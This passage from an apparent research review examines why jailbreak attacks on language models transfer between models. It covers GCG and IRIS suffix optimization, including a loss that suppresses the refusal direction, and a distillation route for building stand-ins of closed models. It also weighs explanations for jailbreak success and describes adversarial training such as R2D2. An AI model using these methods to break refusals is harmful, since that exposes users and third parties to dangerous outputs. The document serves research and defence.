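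These findings don't conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' theory, but they support it less than the shared term "feature" suggests. In the image work, a feature is a pattern in the input that predicts the right label. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it is a property of the response, such as being a list. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that an ordinary, useful ability can suppress refusal, and fine-tuning models on harmless answers in a uniform style had a similar effect without a suffix. But they don't have evidence that a nonsense string contains patterns that any model would learn from similar text. Transfer is a more direct test of that, because a string with such patterns should work on many models.

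### GCG against commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes against Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third against those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new harmful requests to five commercial models. Each figure is the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
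|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but no entry in the table matches this figure. The results overview gives 87.9% and 53.6%, which also differ from the table. In the table, GPT-3.5 complied with nearly nine in ten requests and GPT-4 with just under half when the attacker could try four suffixes on each. With one short suffix, the best rates were 47.4% and 34.5%. The count for PaLM 2 is even more lenient, because the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and counted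 a success if any of them complied.

Claude 2's rate of 2.1% amounts to about eight successful requests. None of the same requests succeeded without a suffix, so the suffixes had some effect, but this is little evidence that all models share a weakness.

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was the easiest target because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, is partly a copy of it. Researchers had long known that image attacks transfer especially well between a model and another trained to imitate its outputs. Claude had no such copy among the source models. The proposed test was to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether attacks on the originals improved. However, the team also found that suffixes optimized against LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success against a range of models, not just Claude, which complicates this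 explanation.

In the first half of a 500-step run, the suffix worked better and better on models outside the search. In the second half, its success on those models declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. Longer optimization evidently overfits the suffix to peculiarities of the source models that other models don't share.

### Poor transfer in a wider test

The 2023 results encouraged the belief that GCG suffixes transfer easily between models. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the method with the same groups of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes per group, used the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge responses, and reported how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request.

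Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT, Koala and the smaller Guanaco, but the average increase was close to zero on all six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Two other attacks, one using beam search and the other a genetic algorithm, gave similar results. Meade and colleagues also repeated the original set-up, where they got success rates like the original ones on four of the same open models and reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5. They conclude that their results differ from the original study's mainly because they tested more models with thorough safety training.

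The developers of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling trained them towards preferred responses (preference optimization), while the other models learned only from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). This difference mattered even when Meade and colleagues attacked a model directly. After 100 steps of GCG, suffixes raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on most of the supervised fine-tuned models the researchers tracked, but did not raise it at all on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B.

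Meade and colleagues made one of those fine-tuned models by training the Llama 2 base model to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat, using the chat model's responses. The copy was almost as safe as the preference-optimized models on ordinary harmful requests. But attacks on it succeeded within the first few steps, so it had learned the chat model's refusals without learning its robustness to attack.

The sturdier models may not owe their resistance to preference optimization itself. In the most controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a single dataset twice, once by fine-tuning and once by preference optimization, and GCG broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimization to work properly. The companies behind the sturdier models had also used far more data, and several had paid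 people to search for failures. The resistance could come from preference optimization, the extra data or the search for failures.

The study is also weaker evidence about shared weaknesses than about GCG. On Llama 2 13B Chat, suffixes optimized directly against the model raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. So when suffixes failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, the search may have been too weak to find the flaws the two models share. Geisler and colleagues later got much higher success rates on Llama models by changing the attack's objective. Meade and colleagues say that transferable suffixes may exist, and claim only that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

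### A few suffixes that work widely

Average success rates hide how much suffixes differ in effectiveness. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) optimized one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, using a single source model each time. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five models. Fewer than 10% worked widely, but those that did were often more effective on a request than the suffix optimized for it. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests when each had its own suffix, while the best single suffix, optimized for just one request, succeeded on 88%.

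Transfer to other models improved even more. The best attack success rate on one version of Mistral rose from 22% with individual suffixes to 82% with the best universal one, and the rate on Vicuna rose from 50% to 94%. Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed hard to attack with suffixes developed on other models. These percentages are somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix using the same 50 requests on which they scored it.

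This partly reconciles the earlier studies. Suppose one suffix in ten transfers well. Three independent runs would have a 73% chance of producing none that do, compared with 0.5% for 50 runs. Someone who makes three suffixes and reports the average will probably find little transfer, while someone who makes 50 and reports the best will find a good deal. A developer who wants to know what an attacker could do should care about the best suffix.

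Huang and colleagues give three reasons, each with some support, why a suffix might work better on other requests than on the one it was made for. First, GCG stops far short of the best possible suffix, so luck plays a large part, and restarting the search with ten random seeds produced suffixes of very uneven quality. Second, some requests yielded better suffixes than others, even after averaging over the seeds. Third, the objective seems poor. A suffix made for another request did better on average than the suffix made for the request itself, which suggests that forcing one particular opening sentence can lead the search to worse suffixes.

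They suspected that the widely effective suffixes switch off refusal in general, and built an attack called IRIS to do so deliberately. Its loss is

L = −(1 − β) log p(y | x, s) + β Σ (r̂ · h)²

where r̂ is the refusal direction, h is an activation at the last input token, and the sum runs over all the layers. The first term makes a chosen response y likely, as in GCG. The second penalizes any activity along the refusal direction. For y, they used the answer that the source model gives when someone removes its refusal direction by hand.

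They optimized suffixes on Llama 3 alone and tested them on 50 requests not used in the search. In the table, AutoDAN refers to the genetic algorithm from Meade and colleagues' study. The algorithm evolves readable prompts rather than nonsense.

| Attack, with Llama 3 as the source | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
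| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% |

The strongest version also succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview and 66% of those to o3-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. All these rates are for one selected suffix, and the newest models tested date from early 2025.

Suppressing Llama 3's refusal signal produced strings that made OpenAI's models refuse less, even though Llama 3 can't easily be called a copy of those models in the way that Vicuna was a copy of GPT-3.5. Most of the gain remains without the new target response. On Llama 3 itself, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with the usual affirmative opening, compared with 58% for the full method and 2% for GCG. Refusal appears to work similarly enough in these models for one model's signal to be a useful guide to another's.

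### What a transferring suffix does inside a model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and did this for Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model. A Llama 3 70B judge scored the responses, and its verdicts matched a person's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

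Three of their measurements use the refusal direction, v. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation for the same request with a suffix, then

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = the length of (a′ − a) after removing the part along v

Connectivity is how strongly the plain request triggers refusal. The push is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the model in other directions.

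For example, suppose activations had three numbers and v were (1, 0, 0). Suppose also that a suffix changes the request's activation from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 4). The dot product with v falls from 4 to 1, so the push is 3. The other two numbers change by 3 and 4, so the orthogonal shift is √(3² + 4²), or 5. The suffix weakens the refusal signal, but it changes the rest of the activation more.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from all three measurements. The table shows their coefficients converted to odds ratios. Each is the factor by which the odds of success change when one measurement rises by a standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

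| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 21.1 | 31.5 | 37.0 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Suffixes with a larger push succeed more often on every model. For a suffix with a 1% chance of success on Qwen, one more standard deviation of push corresponds to a chance of about 18%, compared with about 3% on Llama 3.2. A larger orthogonal shift predicts more success on all four models when it is the only predictor, but after accounting for the push, it predicts more success on two models and less on the other two. The measurements and their interactions explain 19% of the variance on Llama 3.2, compared with 50% to 69% on the other models.

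Whether a suffix made for one request works on another depends surprisingly little on how similar the requests are in meaning. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variance in whether a suffix carried over, and practically none on Vicuna. This suggests that the weakness these suffixes exploit isn't closely tied to the topic, which fits Huang and colleagues' guess that the successful ones act on refusal in general.

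Ball and colleagues measured the push on the same request to which they then applied the suffix, so their measurement describes what happens inside a model when an attack transfers, but doesn't explain why a string optimized elsewhere has that effect. Rewarding a larger push during the search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and rewarding a larger orthogonal shift raised it only from 1.5% to 2.7%. IRIS, which also targets the refusal direction, was far more successful on a larger Llama model.

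Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2, where successes were so rare that the analysis found no significant pattern. The two models could still share a single weakness. For example, the same kind of push might overcome refusal in both, but need a strength of 1 in Qwen and 3 in Llama 3.2. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 would then be strong enough to work on Qwen, while a search on Qwen could stop at 1, which is too weak for Llama 3.2. A high transfer rate to an easy target may therefore reflect how easy the target is more than what the two models have in common.

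### Similar models and shared failures

In the most extensive comparison of models, Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests and sent all 10,329 resulting inputs to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most of these inputs use methods such as role-play, translation and encodings rather than optimized suffixes, so the results bear on jailbreaks in general more than on GCG. That distinction could matter because Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that different kinds of jailbreak depend on different internal mechanisms.

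To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's activation at the last token of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were nearest. The similarity of two models is

number of neighbour pairs found in both models / number found in either

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a prompt are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in another. Two of the four neighbours appear in both lists, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.5. With 100 neighbours out of 10,000, two unrelated arrangements of the prompts would score about 0.005. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. Because the measure compares only which prompts are close together, it works for models whose activations have different lengths. The prompts are harmless, so refusal should have little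 influence on the score.

They then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They measured this as the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target. Prediction was never poor between very similar models, but between dissimilar ones it was sometimes poor and sometimes good. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

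Similar models often come from the same company, though, and may share training data and safety training. A correlation can't show whether similarity itself or one of these other factors causes them to fail together, so Angell and colleagues tried to change similarity directly. They trained a student model on a teacher model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, choosing a teacher from a different family. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests after training. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

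| Teacher | Student | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. Angell and colleagues also ran GCG on the students before and after distillation. The suffixes found after distillation transferred better in all three pairs, whatever minimum strength on the student was required. An attacker could exploit this by collecting ordinary replies from a closed model, training an open model on them, and finding jailbreaks for the open model to use on the closed one.

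This is the test that Zou and colleagues asked for in 2023, and it supports their account of why Vicuna was a good stand-in for GPT-3.5. It is better evidence of causation than the correlation, but it doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. Distillation also changes how a student phrases its answers, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals, which changes the set of jailbreaks that count as strong. A student trained on replies from a third model would be a useful comparison. If attacks on it transferred to the original teacher just as well, the benefit would come from the extra training rather than from resemblance to the teacher.

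Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work because of a deeper flaw in how models represent their inputs, not merely because safety training fails to generalize. Their evidence is also consistent with the possibility that models with similar representations generalize from safety training in similar ways, and so fail to refuse the same harmful requests. In that case, incomplete generalization would still cause the failures, and the similar representations would explain why different models share them.

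### Inherited weights, shared data and copied replies

The clearest case of a shared weakness is between a model and the versions fine-tuned from it. Companies often fine-tune released open models. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, ran GCG on several released chat models and tested the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. In every case, prompts made on the original model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than prompts made on an unrelated model. A simple linear classifier could also predict which prompts would transfer, using only the original model's hidden states. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so it makes sense that the fine-tuned version keeps many of the original's flaws.

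Models in the same family are less closely related when they don't share weights. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 come from the same developer but have separate weights. Meade and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer reliably between them, although the attack they used was too weak to settle whether such transfer is possible.

A weakness to image attacks may be shared only by nearly identical models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimized images to make models with vision comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were optimized against but had little or no effect on others, even those that used the same image encoder or language model. They transferred partially only between near-copies, such as checkpoints from one training run.

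*FORCE* (2025) offers a reason why image attacks often transfer poorly between models. It blended the internal activity produced by two successful image attacks on LLaVA 1.5 7B. The blends still worked as attacks in the later layers but failed in the earlier ones, suggesting that each attack works only within a small, separate region there. The paper infers that image attacks depend on details of early processing that differ from one model to the next. A search over tokens may have less room to exploit such details than a search over pixels, because it has to choose from a fixed vocabulary of text fragments that most models have seen in similar contexts. But GCG's attacks transfer less well late in a run, which suggests that text attacks can also fit these details, only more slowly.

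| Relationship between source and target | Example | How well attacks transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Target fine-tuned from the source | Tan and colleagues' released models | Better than from unrelated models, in every case |
| Source trained on the target's replies | Angell and colleagues' students | Better than before this training |
| Same developer, separate weights | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Not reliably, with a weak attack |
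| Different developers | Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 2% with GCG, 22% with IRIS added |
| Different models with vision | Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues' image attacks | Little or not at all |

Inherited weights and copied replies can therefore both produce shared weaknesses, but they don't explain all the transfer between companies. Suffixes that IRIS found using Llama 3 also worked on several of OpenAI's models, and the original GCG suffixes had some success on PaLM 2 and Claude 1. Zou and colleagues suggest that we should expect some overlap among language models trained on similar sources. This is plausible because developers use much of the same public text and teach their models to refuse similar requests in similar words. Public text also contains many chatbot replies, so one company's model can learn from another's even if nobody intended to distil it.

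None of these experiments varied the pre-training data while keeping the safety training fixed, or the reverse, so the contribution of each remains unknown. The distillation results give a rough lower limit on the influence of copying another model's replies. Training one company's model on replies from another's to harmless instructions was enough to make attacks developed on the first model more effective against the second, even though those replies didn't show how the second model handles harmful requests.

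## What a successful attack shows about safety training

When a search finds an input that makes a model comply, it shows that the model can do something its developers tried to prevent, but it doesn't prove that safety training failed to generalize. Angell and colleagues also blame a deeper flaw, and the failure could also come from other parts of the model's training or from a weakness common to all neural networks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood and treats the best-known explanation as a hypothesis.

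### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes a two-part explanation for why such attacks succeed. The first part is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, it can ask the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. That instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favours following it. A refusal rarely follows such a phrase in ordinary text, so pre-training then favours carrying on. Wei and colleagues argue that more data won't remove this conflict, because the training objective itself trades safety against staying close to the pre-trained model.

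Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. One example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read it during pre-training, but safety training examples probably don't include it.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the responses by hand. On GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% for asking for a neutral greeting and 3% for no attack. Forbidding the usual refusal phrases succeeded on 25%, and reversing those rules succeeded on none. The differences are small: the agreeable opening succeeded on only five more requests than the neutral greeting, and forbidding refusal phrases on only eight more than the reversed rules. Asking for an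 agreeable opening never worked on Claude v1.3.

The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the input. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes this as a capability threshold, above which the attack works unless safety training covers that encoding. Models below the threshold misread the request and respond harmlessly.

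Safety training can protect a model against only a narrow range of attacks, as it did with Claude v1.3. Every role-play attack failed on this model, which refused even a harmless request presented as role-play. But a combination of simple attacks succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests.

The two causes are hard to separate. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request and let GPT-4 reply in plain text, the success rate fell from 34% to 9%. They infer that refusal depends on how the reply opens, and the agreeable phrase exploits the same dependence. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests for mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. That doesn't isolate the cause either, because two attacks that are each too weak to overcome refusal might do so together. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses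 only indirectly, because the companies kept the models and their training private.

### Where optimized suffixes fit

An optimized suffix most directly illustrates competing objectives. GCG searches for a string that makes an affirmative opening likely, which automates the tactic of asking the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. Some of the strings contain a readable version of that instruction. Zou and colleagues found one with a fragment that roughly amounted to an instruction to repeat the user's request after an agreeable word, although the search had started from meaningless filler.

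Zou and colleagues point out that developers mostly train models against attacks that people write by hand. A string of optimized tokens looks nothing like those attacks, which is the case for mismatched generalization. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a model comply. When Arditi and colleagues added random suffixes of the same length, which were presumably just as unfamiliar, the refusal signal stayed strong. Mismatched generalization may explain why the model had not learned to withstand the suffix, but it doesn't explain what the suffix does.

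In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) examined what optimized strings contain. Their search rediscovered some tricks that people use, such as switching languages or writing the request as a programming command. The strings also included open brackets, which led the model to close them and continue the user's text as if it were its own, and "glitch tokens", which models handle erratically. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the programming commands might work through competing objectives. Glitch tokens seem more likely to work because of a gap in the training data. One search can evidently exploit several weaknesses, even within the same string.

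### Fragility without safety training

The rival explanation is that neural networks are fragile in general, and refusal is one of many behaviours that a search can override. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker can almost always construct an input that makes a trained network produce any chosen behaviour. Adversarial inputs also worked on the image classifiers of 2013, which had no safety training.

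Language models without safety training are also easy to steer. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put before each one that would make a pre-trained model choose a particular next token. They tested Llama 7B and two sizes of Falcon. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. Adding four tokens or fewer could sometimes make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

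Safety-trained models have the same weakness when the target output is harmless. Geiping and colleagues used GCG to make Llama 2 7B Chat output a fixed sequence of random numbers. The attack raised the probability of that sequence from 0% to 100%, and the 70B version behaved similarly.

There is also a mathematical argument. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for almost all possible weights, a standard transformer can produce any output vectors from some input vectors. The idea is easiest to see with a single number. A typical layer normalizes its input, computes a correction and adds it to the original input:

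output = x + correction(normalized x)

Normalization keeps the correction added to x within limits, say between −1 and 1. An input of x = 49 then gives an output of at most 50, and x = 51 gives at least 50. Because the output changes continuously between them, some x in that range gives exactly 50. The same reasoning works for any other output, however the correction was trained.

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that we should be cautious about judging a model's safety from its outputs alone when someone can manipulate the inputs. But their proof assumes the attacker can choose the input vectors freely, whereas a user can only choose tokens. The proof doesn't directly cover prompts or text generated one token at a time.

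General fragility can't be the whole explanation either. It explains how a search can force an output that the attacker already knows, such as a list of numbers. But attackers usually want answers they couldn't have written themselves, and a universal suffix gets such answers to many requests it wasn't optimized for. Training also affects how easily attacks succeed. Qi and colleagues' recovery training halved GCG's success rate on one set of requests, and a model that Meade and colleagues trained to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat copied its refusals but was much easier to break.

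### What would separate the explanations

Angell and colleagues propose that the deeper flaw lies in how models represent their inputs. They started from this hypothesis, and they say the specific mechanism remains unknown. They also don't rule out failure to generalize as part of the cause.

Experiments that change one part of training at a time would help.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
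|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Reduce the pressure to follow instructions, with the same safety examples | Attacks need more search |
| Mismatched generalization | Make the safety examples more varied, with the same objectives | Attacks unlike any of the examples also need more search |
| General fragility | Train the model in a harmless habit as thoroughly as in refusal | Breaking the habit takes about as much search as breaking refusal |
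| Flawed representations | Combine each of two sets of pre-training data with each of two sets of safety examples | Models share attacks when they share pre-training data, whatever their safety examples |

The third experiment would be the most direct test of whether the weakness is specific to safety training. Researchers could, for instance, train a model to always answer cooking questions in French, using as many and as varied examples as they use for refusal, and then measure how much computation GCG needs to get an answer in English. Geiping and colleagues' attacks that force a model to output random numbers come close to such a test, but forcing an exact sequence is a different task from overriding a trained behavior. More than one of the experiments could give a positive result, since the explanations don't exclude one another.

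### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Another mathematical result concerns prompts themselves. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the probabilities a model gives to text as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s changes the weights, because whichever part was more likely to produce s gains. The odds of the bad part against the good part become

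α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good part. After six sentences the odds are about even, and after nine they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part.

The theorem makes this precise. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 to 1, and the bad part has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative. The average gain per sentence in the logarithm of P₋(s) / P₊(s) is at least β, which is about 2.3 in the example. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and the number of sentences it needs is about

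(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With ε at 0.1, the example requires a prompt of eight sentences. If better safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need eleven, so making bad behaviour much rarer adds little to the prompt's length.

The theorem assumes that the bad part remains bad on average after every possible prompt, and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets. People often leave out these conditions and shorten the theorem to the claim that a suitable prompt can elicit any behaviour that a model still has some chance of producing. A model that reliably recovers might not meet the conditions. If it had a 90% chance of breaking off after every harmful sentence, the probability of n harmful sentences in a row would be at most 0.1ⁿ, so no part that always stayed harmful could keep a fixed weight α as the text grew longer. The theorem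 also requires a long enough prompt and covers only the next sentence of the reply, so it doesn't guarantee a full harmful answer.

We learn even less from the theorem about how hard it is to find the prompt. The proof constructs one by sampling sentences from the bad part, but nobody can extract that part from a real model. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to make disagreeable statements and fed sentences from the copy to the original. The original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to their estimate from the theory. So such prompts can be easy to find for someone who can build a good stand-in for the bad part. The theorem puts no limit on the attempts or computation needed by an attacker who has only a chat window. Its prompts are also several sentences of bad behaviour, so it doesn't explain why 20 tokens of nonsense can work.

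The estimated β was five times as large for the chat model as for the pre-trained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

### Existence and frequency

If almost every model has prompts that elicit harmful answers, finding one is weak evidence of how well a particular model's safety training generalized. The frequency of these prompts and the work needed to find them are better evidence.

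A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, suffixes of 20 tokens. If one in 10⁶⁰ of them made a model comply with a certain request, about 10³⁰ suffixes would work, yet random typing would practically never produce one. Someone who had tried a billion random suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶, and the chance that any of them worked would be about 4 in 10³⁴.

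A standard GCG run makes only 256,000 evaluations, but it could still succeed because the gradient and the results of earlier steps guide the search. Success would show that a working suffix exists and that someone with the weights can find it. It would not show how common working suffixes are, whether one in 10²⁰ or one in 10⁶⁰. Best-of-N draws its alterations at random, so its success rate per attempt does estimate how often alterations work, but only for the kind it samples.

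A search can also miss a fairly common prompt. ARCA failed on nearly nine in ten of Carlini and colleagues' test cases, even though their outputs had a probability of about one in a million.

### Contrived inputs and ordinary use

Ordinary users won't type an optimized suffix by accident, so these attacks are little evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. They still matter because attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and the victim doesn't have to type the string. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that reads a user's email, where a third party could plant the attack in a message. They also defend worst-case tests when there is no attacker, much as engineers might test a self-driving car in conditions that nobody would deliberately create.

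Attacks in readable language also succeed, so the weakness is not limited to nonsense strings. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, the highest rate of any category. Encoding tricks, direct attempts to override instructions and small alterations to the text each produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Persuasion also works on current models for some requests.

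Even so, a readable attack differs from an ordinary request because somebody designed it to get past a refusal. Its effect also varies widely between models. In the MLCommons tests, attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, but three of the five large systems did better under attack than without it. To find out how often safety training fails ordinary users, researchers have to test requests that weren't designed as attacks.

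### Failing to refuse and pursuing a wrong goal

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance. Changing the surface form of a harmful request changes the model's response, even though the intent stays the same. This description does not attribute a goal to the model.

Goal misgeneralization requires a system to competently pursue a wrong goal, as the agent in the coin game did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had nearly always meant collecting the coin. Researchers could recognize the wrong goal because the agent kept heading for the same place after they changed the conditions.

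An attacked chat model fails by going along with the attacker's aim, rather than by consistently pursuing one of its own. It gives harmful instructions when the attacker asks for them, and random numbers when the attacker optimizes for random numbers.

Goal misgeneralization and failures to refuse are easy to confuse because greater ability can make both worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a more capable system can pursue the wrong goal more competently. Greater ability can also make a failure to refuse worse, as it did when GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. A more competent harmful answer is therefore not evidence of a wrong goal. Better evidence would be a model that, without being asked, worked towards the same unintended outcome in many different situations and found ways around obstacles.

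## How language models are trained against attacks

Developers who discover a successful attack can train the model to refuse it. But anyone with the weights can then search again and find an attack that works on the retrained model. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by repeating the search throughout training, so that the model keeps learning from attacks that work on its current version.

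### The min-max objective

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard objective, which comes from work on image classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y the correct output and L the loss. T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, and δ is one of them. The inner maximum is a search for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the input that the search found. Researchers must choose T(x), and most of the methods below differ mainly in that choice.

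For chat models, the inner search usually has a specific goal, which is to make a particular harmful answer ŷ likely. The outer step then combines a "toward" loss, which makes a safe answer y more likely, with an "away" loss, which makes ŷ less likely:

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

Suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.6. The loss is 2.3 − 0.5, or 1.8. If an update changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, the loss falls to −2.8.

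The search has to continue during training because each update changes which attacks work. *MixAT* (2025) tested a shortcut in which all the attacks came from the model as it was before this training. On Llama 3 8B, the share of requests that at least one attack could break was 52.5% with this shortcut and 25% with attacks generated during training.

### R2D2 and the cost of GCG

The most direct approach would be to run GCG on every harmful example at every training step. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that a single GCG attack on a 7B model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 500 training steps with eight attacks each would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

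Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), saves time by never finishing an attack. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step it draws eight of them, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current weights, and trains the model on the results. A prompt that stays in the pool for the whole run gets about 110 GCG steps, compared with 500 in a standard attack. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The loss is

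−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

where t is the opening that GCG is trying to elicit and r is a fixed refusal.

Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train the Mistral 7B base model, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. Because Llama 2 has a different base model, a fairer test of R2D2's effect is the comparison with Zephyr 7B, which shares the Mistral base and had much the same training without R2D2. The R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr to every attack they tried. The improvement was smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, including PAIR and TAP, and the researchers suggest that training may need several different kinds of attack.

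### Perturbing the embeddings

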